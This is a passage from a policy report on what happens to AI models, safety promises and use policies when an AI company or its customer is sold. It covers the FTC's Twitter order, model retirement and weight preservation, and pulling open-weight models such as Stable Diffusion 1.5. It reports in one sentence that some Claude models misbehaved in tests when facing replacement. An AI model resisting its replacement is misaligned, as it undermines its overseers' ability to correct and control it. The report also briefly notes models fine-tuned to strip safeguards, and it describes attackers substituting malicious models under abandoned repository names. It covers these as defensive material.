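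These terms are harder to escape than a framework, because OpenAI can rewrite its thresholds but its management cannot remove the committee's power to overrule its decisions. If OpenAI broke the terms, the foundation could use its control of the board, and the attorneys general could go to court. Customers and users cannot enforce the terms themselves and would have to persuade one of those offices to act.

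A buyer that wanted to take control from the foundation would have to deal with the same two attorneys general. If OpenAI sold only the weights of an older model, though, the terms might not bind the buyer. Few other labs face this kind of supervision, because it comes from charity law. Fennick is an ordinary company, so it could be sold without either attorney general having a say.

### The Twitter order

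The FTC's order against Twitter passed to a new owner. Twitter had asked users for contact details to secure their accounts and then used them to target advertising, which broke a 2011 settlement with the agency. In May 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million and accept a stricter order. According to JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' articles, the order's main duties were to run a broad privacy and security programme, limit employees' access to personal data, and notify the FTC of breaches. The order bound Twitter "and its successors and assigns". Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later merged it into a new company, X Corp., which became bound by the order.

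X Corp. first tried to get out of the FTC's order through the courts. In *United States v. Twitter, Inc* (2023), in the Northern District of California, X and the government disagreed about what the court had ordered in 2022, when it told Twitter and its successors to consent to the FTC's new terms. The judge turned X down. In May 2026, X filed a *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* with the FTC, asking the agency to lift its order or let it end in 2026 instead of 2042, the date given by EPIC, a privacy group that opposes the petition. X put the cost of compliance at close to $17 million.

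X mainly argues that the order punishes "a company that no longer exists", as the FTC (2026) summarised it when asking for comments. X says that everyone responsible for the violations has left and that it has since built a strong privacy programme. A group of lawmakers replied that "a name change and new leadership do not undo that legal continuity" (Sen. Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Colleagues Demand FTC Reject X's Petition to Evade Privacy Obligations*). They argued that otherwise any company could escape an order by merging or renaming itself.

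The lawmakers have the stronger argument on this point. The order names successors so that it will still apply after the people who made it necessary have left, and Musk could read it before he bought the company. X's supporters are more convincing when they criticize the order's length. Villafranco (2026), in *Rethinking FTC Order Duration*, argues that the agency has not seriously reconsidered its standard 20-year term in decades. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026) adds that officials could use such long supervision to pressure a company over the speech it carries. Twelve states led by Iowa also backed the petition, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026).

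X also argues that the order hinders its AI work. Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) mentions this complaint alongside the fact that Grok trains on American users' posts by default. The order's definition of protected information excludes anything users intend to make public, so its data rules do little to restrict training on public posts, though they do limit what X can do with private data. In a July 22 letter, Sen. Ed Markey's office (2026) rejected the AI argument along with X's others.

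The FTC may still be sympathetic to that argument. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the agency to review its existing orders and seek to change or end any that "unduly burden AI innovation", as Holland & Knight noted. An order that names successors binds a new owner only as long as the regulator keeps it. This order had already bound the company for three and a half years under Musk when X filed its petition.

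### Should a framework bind the next owner?

Without a successor clause in its framework, Fennick's promises last only until its founders decide to sell. Such a clause could require any buyer, for two years after a sale, to test Fennick Chat at least as strictly as Fennick did. Customers would gain the most, because they chose the service knowing how Fennick tested it and cannot easily judge a new owner's methods or move elsewhere at short notice. Halden would know about the clause before it made an offer and could pay less.

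Buyers can reasonably object that their own safety policy may be better. A large lab that bought a small one would have to keep running the small lab's tests alongside its own, and tests go out of date quickly. If xAI's MASK limit had bound SpaceX, SpaceX would have had to keep a rule that critics already considered almost worthless. Binding promises could also hurt users, because founders who hope to sell may promise less if promises lower their company's price.

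The clause would need to be binding outside the framework, because a buyer that can rewrite the framework can delete the clause. Fennick could put it in its customers' contracts, or make Halden accept it in a sale agreement that gives customers the right to enforce it. A legislature could also impose it on every sale.

A temporary minimum standard would meet most of the buyers' objection. Halden would keep Fennick's tests and limits for earlier releases until it had run its own tests on the same models and published a comparison. It could switch to a better policy once it had shown that the policy was better. California already makes large developers justify changes to their own frameworks, so extending that duty to buyers of models would be a small change. The temporary standard would help users of Fennick Open much less than users of Fennick Chat.

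## What a new owner can do about models already released

A new owner's promises about earlier releases mean little unless it can still act on those models. Halden can act directly on Fennick Chat, but most of what it can do for users of Fennick Open works only if they notice it.

### Changing a hosted model

Halden should retest Fennick Chat first, because Fennick's old results may no longer apply to the service. Fennick tested the model with its own filters and standing instructions. If Halden moves the model to new servers and uses different filters, the same question may get a different answer. Halden should repeat Fennick's tests on the new set-up, compare the results, and then test whatever Fennick left out.

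Filtering is the quickest repair. If the retest finds that the model gives wrong medicine doses for children, Halden can block those questions the same day without changing the weights. The filter will refuse some legitimate questions from pharmacists, and people will sometimes get round it by rewording. Engineers can instead update the model by retraining it to remove the fault itself. But retraining can also change other behaviour unintentionally, as OpenAI found with its flattering version of GPT-4o. Halden therefore needs to rerun all the tests after each update and keep the previous version ready.

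Restricting access works when the risk depends on who is using the model. Character.AI did this when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations. Halden could allow medical questions only from customers who agree to have a clinician check the answers, although Fennick's existing contracts may entitle customers to broader access.

These measures reach every user at once if Halden controls every server, but cloud companies sometimes run a model on their own terms. The retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, for instance, apply only to the platforms Anthropic operates. Amazon sets its own schedule for Bedrock, and Google does the same for the version of Claude it manages. If Fennick had a similar arrangement, Halden would have to find out which companies were serving Fennick Chat and ask each to apply the fix.

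### Retiring a hosted model

Shutting down a hosted model removes its risks but breaks whatever customers have built on it, so providers give notice. OpenAI promises at least six months for models in general release, though a preview model may get only two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. On November 23, 2026, it told developers that it will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, exactly 60 days later.

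Many customers still switch models only after the old one has shut down. *When the Model Retires* estimates that 82% of the code changes that moved applications off a retired model came after the shutdown date, and that the median change came 39 days after it. The proportion of late changes was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, a set of tools for building assistants that OpenAI closed after a year's notice.

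Longer notice probably helps, but this comparison exaggerates the effect. Developers had more reason to plan their move off the Assistants API, which meant rewriting code, than off a Claude model, which often meant changing one name. OpenAI gave 183 days' notice for an early vision model, and 97% of the changes still came late. A late change also doesn't always mean that a product broke. Two researchers read a sample of the late changes and classed 40% as repairs to a live application and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a breakdown.

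Some failures are hard to spot because the application hides the error, as happened in 8% of the genuine moves that the researchers read. One tool for identifying animal breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A clinic's assistant that failed in the same way might show every parent the same default dose.

Notices can also fail to reach the person who needs them. An email to the account that created the access key won't help if the account belongs to a contractor who has left, and several developers learned of a retirement only when their requests failed. *When the Model Retires* recommends putting the warning in the model's responses, where the running software can record it. A buyer has an extra reason to do this, since Fennick's customers may well ignore an email from a company they have never heard of.

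How much notice Halden gives should depend on why it is retiring the model. If it only wants to save money, it can give a year's notice. If it has found a serious fault, it can filter the dangerous questions and keep the rest of the service going while customers move. An immediate shutdown makes sense only when no filter is good enough.

### Keeping the weights of retired models

A provider can retire a model without deleting it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic pledged to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Its reasons included that researchers can still learn from old models, that some users value them, and that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. More speculatively, Anthropic thinks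 that models might have interests of their own. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything other labs had done.

An owner can keep a model's weights and still take the model out of service. Anthropic retires models because its costs rise roughly in line with the number it runs. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but still offers to paying subscribers. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it is not committing to do the same for every model.

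Stored copies also let investigators rerun a retired model if somebody sues over one of its answers years later.

Anthropic's pledge to keep model weights for at least its lifetime as a company does not mention a sale, so its effect would depend on the form of the deal. If a buyer kept Anthropic as a subsidiary, the pledge would survive, but the buyer could rewrite it like any other voluntary policy. If Anthropic merged into the buyer, its lifetime as a company would arguably end, even though the buyer would still have the weights. After an asset sale, Anthropic could keep the pledge only by retaining copies, which the buyer might forbid. If Anthropic closed, the pledge would lapse when outsiders most needed someone to hold the weights.

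A lab could avoid this by making any buyer accept the pledge for a fixed number of years. It could also leave copies with an outside archive that opens them only to investigators and approved researchers. Both options need strong security. An archive would attract thieves, and it would contain models the lab had withdrawn because they were dangerous.

### Repairing an open-weight model

Halden can retest Fennick Open, but it has no control over the copies that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Beyond retesting, Halden can only issue a warning, release a corrected version, remove the official download and send requests to repositories.

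A warning on the repository page reaches people who visit the page. It should name the affected versions, describe the fault and tell users what to do. When to publish it depends on the fault. Halden should warn users about the dosing fault at once, because nobody gains much by exploiting it. If Halden has found a trick that makes the model send out passwords, it should prepare the fix before publishing the warning, as Drupal's security team does.

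If Halden publishes a corrected model at the same address, software that always fetches the latest version will pick it up automatically, but anyone who has fine-tuned the old weights will have to repeat that work on the new ones. *When the Model Retires* gives an idea of the burden, although it covers hosted models. Applications that used a fine-tuned model needed a median of 693 added lines of code to move to a new one, while those that only sent prompts needed a median of six.

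Publishing a fix may also increase Halden's legal risk in the EU, because the new product-liability rules would probably cover the corrected version, as they might cover a retrained Fennick Chat. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise Halden to leave the faulty version alone. Lawmakers could remove this incentive by protecting stewards that publish safety fixes in good faith.

Most models on repositories get little attention after release. Castaño, Franch and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face*, examined more than 380,000 models. They sorted the models into two groups, using measures such as how often the files changed and how many people contributed, and 83.5% fell into the low-maintenance group. About 71% of the models had fewer than five recorded changes. Only about 2.5% of the changes were purely corrections, a category that included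 fixing typos.

These figures are from November 2023, and many of the models were probably one person's experiments, which need no upkeep. The well-maintained models averaged 11,390 downloads, against 241 for the others, so neglect is less common where it would do the most damage. However, some owners upload a new file automatically at every step of training, which makes a model look better maintained than it is. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that, as a model ages, changes to its weights become rarer relative to changes in its documentation and settings, so it would be unusual for a buyer to repair the weights of a two-year-old model.

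### Removing the official download

Taking down the official copy is most effective soon after release, before others have made their own, but it still has some value later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal by hosting sites as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, who may not know where else to look.

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) studied 23,947 image models whose makers advertised them for uses that repositories forbid or restrict. About 41% had copies on more than one site, and about 12% were still available after the original site had banned them. These makers and their users had more reason than most to keep copies, so the figures would probably be lower for an ordinary model such as Fennick Open.

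Halden can ask repositories to remove the other copies. They act quickly in clear cases. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes a model containing a hidden program that gave an attacker control of the user's computer, which Hugging Face removed within two days of the report. A model that sometimes gets a dose wrong is not malware, so a repository may leave it up, depending on its policy. Users can also re-upload removed models elsewhere. After another site banned models for making sexual images of real people, users re-uploaded about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

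If Halden deletes the model's whole page, users lose the place where they would look for a warning. It would do better to take down only the weights and leave the page up, with an explanation and a link to the corrected version.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The official page for the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 came down in 2024, but copies of the model still circulate. The removal did not involve a change of ownership, but it shows how hard it is to withdraw a popular open-weight model, especially one that several organisations helped to make.

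According to Runway's chief executive, Patrick Esser of Runway, an AI company in New York, and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich, a German university, developed Stable Diffusion. Another company, Stability AI, supplied computing power to retrain it. Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022, and Stability AI asked the site to take it down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member julien-c flagged the page, said the site did not know what the two companies had agreed, and invited both to respond in public. Runway's chief executive denied any breach and thanked Stability AI for "the compute donation". Stability AI then withdrew its request.

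The dispute therefore ended without a ruling on who had the right to release the model or who should look after it. One user in the discussion argued that the licence on earlier versions was irrevocable and carried over to models built on them. If so, neither company could take back the permission people already had.

The developers had trained Stable Diffusion on images from LAION-5B, an index of billions of web images and captions published by the non-profit LAION. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the index contained 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, including 1,008 that outside checks had confirmed, according to 404 Media. They had compared the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images and analysed the images themselves. According to Fortune (2023), they worked with the Canadian Centre for Child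 Protection and reported the links to law enforcement.

LAION took the index down immediately. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version with more than 2,000 links deleted. The deletions did not change models that developers had already trained. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

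Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in the same week, eight months after the Stanford report, calling this a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". Days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still public. The timing suggests that his question contributed to the removal, although Runway's statement did not mention it or the training data.

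Copies appeared within about a week. A community account with one member on Hugging Face lists a copy dated September 7, 2024, with 2.36 million downloads. Another archive, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, links to a file that it describes as identical to Runway's. When a user, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, reported an error at Runway's old address, someone in the forum recommended the community copy. A user also warned people on another model's page that Runway's download was gone, in a post titled *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*.

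The removal ended Runway's part in distributing the model and may have put off some casual users. But people who kept using it no longer had an official page where they could read about the training data or find a safer model. On Buytaert's principle, whoever runs the community account is responsible for the information on its page, and Hugging Face is responsible for continuing to host that page. Neither trained the model, and a volunteer is unlikely to be able to retrain it.

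### The closure of Weights.gg

OpenAI's purchase of Weights.gg is a contrasting case because the voice-cloning start-up ran a service that could be shut down. Its app, Replay, let people make and share models of other people's voices, including those of Donald Trump and Joe Biden. The company announced in March that it was closing. OpenAI acquired its intellectual property and team, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI quietly acquires AI voice cloning startup Weights.gg*.

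Closing the service stopped everyone from using it to make new clones, whereas Runway could not have stopped all use of its model by deleting a page. The closure was also consistent with OpenAI's caution in 2024, when it showed a voice-cloning tool, Voice Engine, but limited it to selected partners over safety concerns. It is unclear whether Weights.gg was closed for safety reasons.

OpenAI's new rights probably wouldn't help it much against voice models that users had saved elsewhere, since users made those models, and the people whose voices they copied may have a stronger legal claim. Before shutting down, while it still had a full list of what users had shared, a steward in this position could send repositories the digital fingerprints of the most harmful models so the repositories could block exact copies.

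### When a stranger takes the old name

If a buyer deletes the seller's old repository account, a stranger can register the name and supply a harmful model to software that still uses the old address, as Unit 42's researchers showed. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) compares two ways a name can become available: the owner deletes the account and its models, or transfers the models to a new account and then deletes the old one.

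A transfer is more dangerous than a deletion because the software that uses the model keeps working, so developers have no reason to check the address. When an owner deletes a model without transferring it, that software breaks, and developers look for the cause. Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of open-source projects, some of them popular, that referred to names anyone could register. In their tests on Google's and Microsoft's platforms, a program hidden in the substitute model gave them access to the system that ran the model.

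Users can protect themselves by setting their software to fetch one exact revision of the model. Hugging Face identifies each revision with a code derived from its contents, so a stranger's upload will not match and the download should fail. Users can also scan a copy of the model and keep it in storage they control, and search their code for old addresses.

Another defence is a checksum, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the weights changes the code, so a user who knows the original's checksum can confirm that a copy is the same. A user could verify the archive's claim about Stable Diffusion 1.5 this way. A matching checksum shows only that the file is unaltered, so the copy still has any faults the original had.

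These defences have a drawback for the steward, because customers who have pinned their version of Fennick Open or use a stored copy will not receive Halden's corrected one. They need another way to hear about faults, such as a mailing list, and someone on their side who reads it.

The owner and the repository can prevent the attack more simply. If Halden keeps Fennick's old account, it only has to protect the login and leave a notice there. A repository can permanently reserve the names of deleted accounts, or at least those whose models had many downloads. As of September 2025, when Saraf and Balassiano published their research, Hugging Face let new users register such names. Reserving every name would block some harmless reuse, but a new company can choose another name far more easily than thousands of projects can correct their code.

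### What the seller must hand over

A buyer can use few of these tools without information and access that only the seller has. The record should contain at least the following:

- Test results, with the exact questions and settings. Without them Halden cannot repeat Fennick's tests or tell whether the model has changed.
- Known weaknesses, including those the seller decided not to fix. The dosing fault in Fennick Open belongs here.
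- Incident logs, with what the seller did about each case. These may contain users' private conversations, so the seller may need to remove personal details first.
- Training-data records. If researchers find illegal material in a dataset, Halden needs to know whether Fennick used it.
- Contacts. These include the address where people report faults, the business customers, any cloud company that serves the model, and outside researchers who have reported problems before.
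- Control of accounts. Halden needs the repository pages, domain names and mailing lists, because it will use them to publish warnings and fixes.

The repository page is a poor substitute for this record. *When Models Meet Users* summarises a study of 159,000 models on Hugging Face, only 14% of which had their training datasets listed. Stanford's researchers could examine Stable Diffusion's training data because LAION had published its index. If Fennick used a private collection, nobody outside the company could run the same check, and perhaps nobody inside could after a sale.

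The record could follow Anthropic's process for retiring models. When Anthropic retires a model, it writes a post-deployment report and stores it with the weights. The report includes an interview with the model and the company's analysis of how people used it. A seller could write a similar report for every model it sells, with less space for interviews and more for faults. It should finish the report before the deal closes. In a licence-and-hire deal, where the start-up keeps the models, the engineers should write the report for the start-up before they leave.

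### A minimum list of duties

Anthropic says it has one framework for complying with California's SB 53 and other regulations, and a separate voluntary safety policy. The list below likewise separates what a new owner must do from what it can choose to do. It includes only steps a small company could afford, because a buyer without its own safety staff is most likely to need the list.

| Duty | Status | Basis and limits |
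|---|---|---|
| Obtain the handover record before the deal closes | Recommendation | A sale contract can require it |
| Publish a contact for fault reports, and have someone read them | Promise at some labs, otherwise a recommendation | xAI's framework promises downstream users a way to report problems |
| Retest every earlier release still in wide use | Law for some, otherwise a recommendation | The EU requires testing from providers of models with systemic risk, but a buyer that changes nothing may not be the provider |
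| Keep public safety claims true, or withdraw them | Law | American law against deception covers a claim the new owner repeats |
| Warn customers about serious faults | Law in part | Many American courts may require it where the buyer has a continuing relationship with customers. For anonymous downloads it is mostly a recommendation |
| Fix, filter or withdraw a hosted model with a serious fault | Law in part | A company that fails to act may have to pay for the harm, including under the EU's new rules on missing safety updates |
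| Report serious incidents to the authorities | Law for some, otherwise a recommendation | Applies to frontier developers in California and, from January 2027, New York, and to EU providers of models with systemic risk |
| Give notice before retiring a hosted model | Promise | OpenAI and Anthropic publish minimum periods. A customer's contract can make notice binding |
| Post a notice, and if possible a corrected version, before removing open weights | Recommendation | Halden's own claims on the page must still be true |
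| Keep the seller's old accounts | Recommendation | Prevents strangers from taking the names |
| Store the weights and records of retired models securely | Promise at Anthropic, otherwise a recommendation | Anthropic's pledge may end if the company does |

The list does not require a buyer to keep every old model running or to retrain an open-weight model for as long as anyone uses it. Such duties could deter buyers and leave a model with no steward, which is worse than having one who only answers reports and posts warnings. A volunteer who uploads a copy of someone else's model should have lighter duties than a company that buys the original. It would be reasonable to ask the volunteer to say where the file came from and pass on any warnings.

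If lawmakers made only one of the recommendations compulsory, the handover record would be the best choice. It makes retesting, warning and repairing easier, and the seller can usually produce it cheaply before its staff leave. A year after the sale, Halden might have to pay for the same tests again, and some of the incident logs might be gone.

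## Enforcing use policies on hosted models after a change of owner

The steward of a hosted service has to look after the model and also deal with people who misuse the service, which it can do by closing their accounts. Halden would take over the job of dealing with misuse along with Fennick Chat. A customer can also change owners, when somebody buys a company that has built its product on Fennick Chat.

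### From sign-up to ban

Enforcement starts when a customer accepts the provider's terms. Anthropic, for example, requires users to follow its use policy and its policy on which countries it serves. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make its usage policies part of the contract, along with any other guidelines it provides in writing.

The provider also needs some idea of who the customer is. For an ordinary account, it may have only an email address and a payment card. In April 2026 Anthropic was starting to ask some users to verify their identity, for instance when they tried to use certain capabilities, according to *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, a saved Diffchecker comparison of two versions of Anthropic's help page.

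Once people are using the model, the provider watches for violations. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a combination of automatic detection and user reports. One of Anthropic's tools compares uploaded images with the digital fingerprints of known child abuse material, and another looks for uncatalogued abuse material.

Some cases need a person to investigate. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The same accounts asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and had it polish their work reports. These requests revealed some of the group's security precautions, which an investigator who saw only the social media posts would have missed.

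The provider then warns the user, suspends the account or closes it, and a banned user can usually appeal. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). For the second half of 2025, it had reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. Bans rose almost eightfold, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%.

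The rate of mistaken bans at Anthropic is hard to estimate from these numbers. Anthropic reversed less than 0.4% of its bans, but someone running a thousand spam accounts is unlikely to appeal, and some honest users will give up. The higher success rate of appeals could mean that the detection systems made more mistakes or that the reviewers became more generous.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child safety cases in the first half of 2026. Anthropic made 15,079. ChatGPT has far more users than Claude, so the gap is weak evidence of which company enforces its rules better. In February, OpenAI reported banning accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scams and influence operations, including a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026).

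A buyer can lose a lot of this work by accident. If Halden moves customers to its own account system and leaves Fennick's list of banned users behind, those users can sign up again the same day. Halden also needs Fennick's open investigations and undecided appeals. If it replaces Fennick's detection software with its own, it should expect some wrongful bans at first. Fennick has many customers in health care, and software tuned on other people's conversations could easily mistake a pharmacist's question about lethal doses for a threat.

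### Rules for a customer's own users

Many people use a hosted model without having an account with its provider. OpenAI's standard business contract lets customers build its models into their own applications, whose users OpenAI calls end users. In a contract for American government customers, OpenAI requires them to follow its policies and not to "permit End Users" to break them. Anthropic likewise requires schools and their users to follow its use policy. That policy also covers people who reach Claude through a reseller, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

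Some rules apply only to the business between the model's provider and the people it serves. According to ConductAtlas, companies that use Claude for decisions about health care, credit, jobs or housing must have a qualified person review its recommendations before they reach the people affected.

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds an advice app on Fennick Chat, and one patient keeps trying to make it write fake prescriptions. Fennick sees requests from the chain's account and may not know who the patient is. It can tell the chain, which can close the patient's account. If the chain does nothing, Fennick can suspend the chain, but that cuts off all the other patients too. It would be better for the chain to attach a scrambled code identifying the patient to each request, so that Fennick can block one person without learning anyone's name.

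Fennick still has to trust the chain to write its own terms properly, answer Fennick's messages and leave the codes switched on. A new owner of the chain could change all of this within a week.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, lets programmers choose between models from several suppliers. SpaceX agreed in June to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares and closed the deal on August 14, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, among others. Anysphere, one of OpenAI's oldest customers, now belonged to a competitor.

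Anysphere was still the same company after the purchase, so its contract with OpenAI would normally have continued. A supplier that dislikes a customer's new owner usually has to wait until the contract expires or the customer breaks it. A change-of-control clause lets the supplier end the contract early, typically within a limited time after the sale. OpenAI used such a clause in its custom agreement with Cursor.

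On August 28 OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract and proposed to shut off Cursor's access on November 12. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that this was the longest notice the contract allowed. November 12 is 90 days after the purchase closed, which suggests that the contract gave OpenAI 90 days from then. Cursor would keep its current OpenAI models until the shutoff but get no new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

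OpenAI's main reason was that, given its experience with Elon Musk's companies, it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. "It boils down to trust," said Thibault Sottiaux, an OpenAI executive. OpenAI said that Twitter broke a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service by training its own models on the output of OpenAI's, a practice known as distillation. OpenAI added that xAI's own terms are similar.

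The Twitter example is weak evidence that SpaceX would misuse a model, because Twitter seems to have been the supplier. OpenAI had been paying about $2 million a year for Twitter's data until Musk decided the price was too low and cut off access, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. The distillation example is much more relevant. Cursor handles the answers that OpenAI's models give to many programmers, and those answers would be useful for training a rival model. Cursor had already helped build one, Grok 4.5, which it released with SpaceX's AI division in July, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*. OpenAI did not allege that the two companies had used its models' output to build Grok 4.5.

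OpenAI also said that Astra's abilities gave the company more responsibility for knowing how people used the model. Because Astra is unusually good at finding and exploiting security holes, this is a safety argument, while the one about distillation mostly isn't.

Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and that he was talking to OpenAI about a solution. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*, he also said Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Musk wrote that he couldn't care less.

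Users would still have had some ways to reach OpenAI's models inside Cursor. They could enter their own OpenAI access key and pay OpenAI directly, install OpenAI's Codex extension, or connect through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. According to an OpenAI help page, however, personal keys and cloud accounts worked only for chat and agent features on the user's own computer, not for autocomplete, agents running in the cloud, or automated tasks. The change would therefore have barely affected programmers who used Cursor for occasional questions, but teams that had built overnight jobs on an OpenAI model would have had to rebuild them on another model.

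European customers had little protection if their provider wanted to drop them. Constantin noted that the EU's rules on switching between cloud services only help customers who want to leave.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic plans to keep its models in Cursor. Its co-founder Tom Brown said the company would keep increasing the computing power behind Claude there and was "excited for what comes next with them at SpaceX", according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

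OpenAI did not carry out the shutoff. On November 12 it extended Cursor's access without setting a new date. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build at the end of the month, and on December 2 the two companies announced a new agreement. It keeps OpenAI's models in the tool and adds the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). OpenAI said the agreement contains stronger protections on how people can use its models and their output. Neither company has described those protections, and they did not disclose the financial terms either, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

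### Anthropic's ownership rules

Anthropic had been much tougher on another coding tool the year before. In June 2025 it restricted Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Windsurf's users lost access because of a reported purchase that never took place.

Two months later Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's own access to Claude after discovering, according to the newsletter AI Central, that OpenAI employees were using Claude for internal benchmarking before a major model launch. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems. AI Central says Anthropic was enforcing this rule in both cases, but that explanation fits Windsurf poorly, because Windsurf had not yet become part of a rival and Anthropic had only a report that it might.

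Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve companies whose majority owners are in countries where it does not offer its products, such as China, wherever those companies operate. It lists violating its regions policy as a ground for suspending or closing an account. If a Chinese group bought 60% of a Singapore software firm that uses Claude, the firm would become ineligible on the day of the sale, even if its staff, product and customers stayed the same.

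Customers know about this rule beforehand, and it does not depend on whether Anthropic regards the buyer as a competitor. Its weakness is that a percentage is a crude measure of control. An investor with a 45% stake and the right to appoint the chief executive has more influence than one with a 55% stake and no say in how the company works.

### Is a new owner a good reason to cut off a customer?

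There is a reasonably strong case for treating a customer's ownership as a guide to its future conduct. The new owner decides what the customer does next, and the customer's good record is largely due to the previous management. Distillation is hard to detect because requests meant to collect training data can look like ordinary coding work. A provider that waits for proof may act too late, since it cannot get the answers back once a rival has trained on them. The customer also agreed to the clause when it signed the contract.

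OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rule. It said it had enormous respect for Cursor's team, which it had worked with for nearly four years, and acknowledged that developers would suffer most. OpenAI also had something to gain. The market-research firm IDC (2026) argued that the decision turned access to models into a competitive weapon and strengthened Codex by removing a leading alternative way to use OpenAI's models. Codex was one of the three routes that OpenAI recommended to Cursor's users.

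Those routes also complicate the distillation argument. If a programmer had used OpenAI's models in Cursor with a personal key, the answers would still have appeared inside SpaceX's software. The risk would have remained, but it would have been smaller because OpenAI could have monitored and closed each programmer's account, and SpaceX could not have sent requests in bulk through a single contract.

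Anthropic's behaviour suggests that commercial interests matter a great deal. It acted on a rumour when the possible buyer was OpenAI, but it offered Cursor more computing power even though SpaceX is also a competitor and Anthropic sells its own coding agent. Anthropic had a good reason to stay on friendly terms with SpaceX, because it reportedly pays the company $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, a French report that draws on TechCrunch.

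The December agreement supports a middle position, because OpenAI agreed to supply SpaceX on stricter terms while Musk still controlled it. OpenAI could fairly argue that SpaceX accepted those terms only because it was about to lose the models. That may be true, but TechCrunch suggested other explanations: OpenAI wanted the revenue before it sells shares to the public, and SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a data-centre customer. Neither has been confirmed. The new protections are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they would stop distillation.

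A sale seems a good reason to renegotiate and to hold back new models with more dangerous abilities until the buyer has given some assurances, but a much weaker reason to take away models that people already depend on. Fennick could write this into its contracts. If the pharmacy chain is sold, the clause could let Fennick require the new owner to keep Fennick Chat's answers away from anyone training a competing model, allow an auditor to check this, and name someone to handle abuse reports. The chain would keep its current access for, say, six months while they talked, unless Fennick found actual misuse. OpenAI ended up doing something similar with Cursor, but Cursor's users could not have known that in August.

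### When somebody buys the provider

If Halden buys the whole of Fennick, the customers' contracts come with the company, but in an asset sale Fennick has to assign them to Halden. Online services' standard terms usually allow this, often without the customer's consent. The law sometimes limits such terms in consumer contracts. In Germany, section 309 of the Civil Code generally makes them invalid unless they name the new company or let the customer end the contract.

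Large customers can ask for a change-of-control clause of their own. A hospital that sends patients' questions to Fennick Chat might not want Halden to see them, especially if Halden sells software to competing hospitals. With such a clause, the hospital could leave without paying for the rest of its term. Very few small customers have the bargaining power to get one. In the EU, the switching rules that did not help Cursor's users would at least make it easier for customers to leave Halden.

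A new owner's greatest power is to change the terms. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI can revise its business terms alone, and customers accept the new version by continuing to use the service. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) override the customer's agreement wherever the two conflict. Anthropic promises to email customers when it changes its commercial terms, usage policy or regions policy. Such changes are common even without a sale. ConductAtlas has saved five versions of Anthropic's usage policy, the latest from October 2026.

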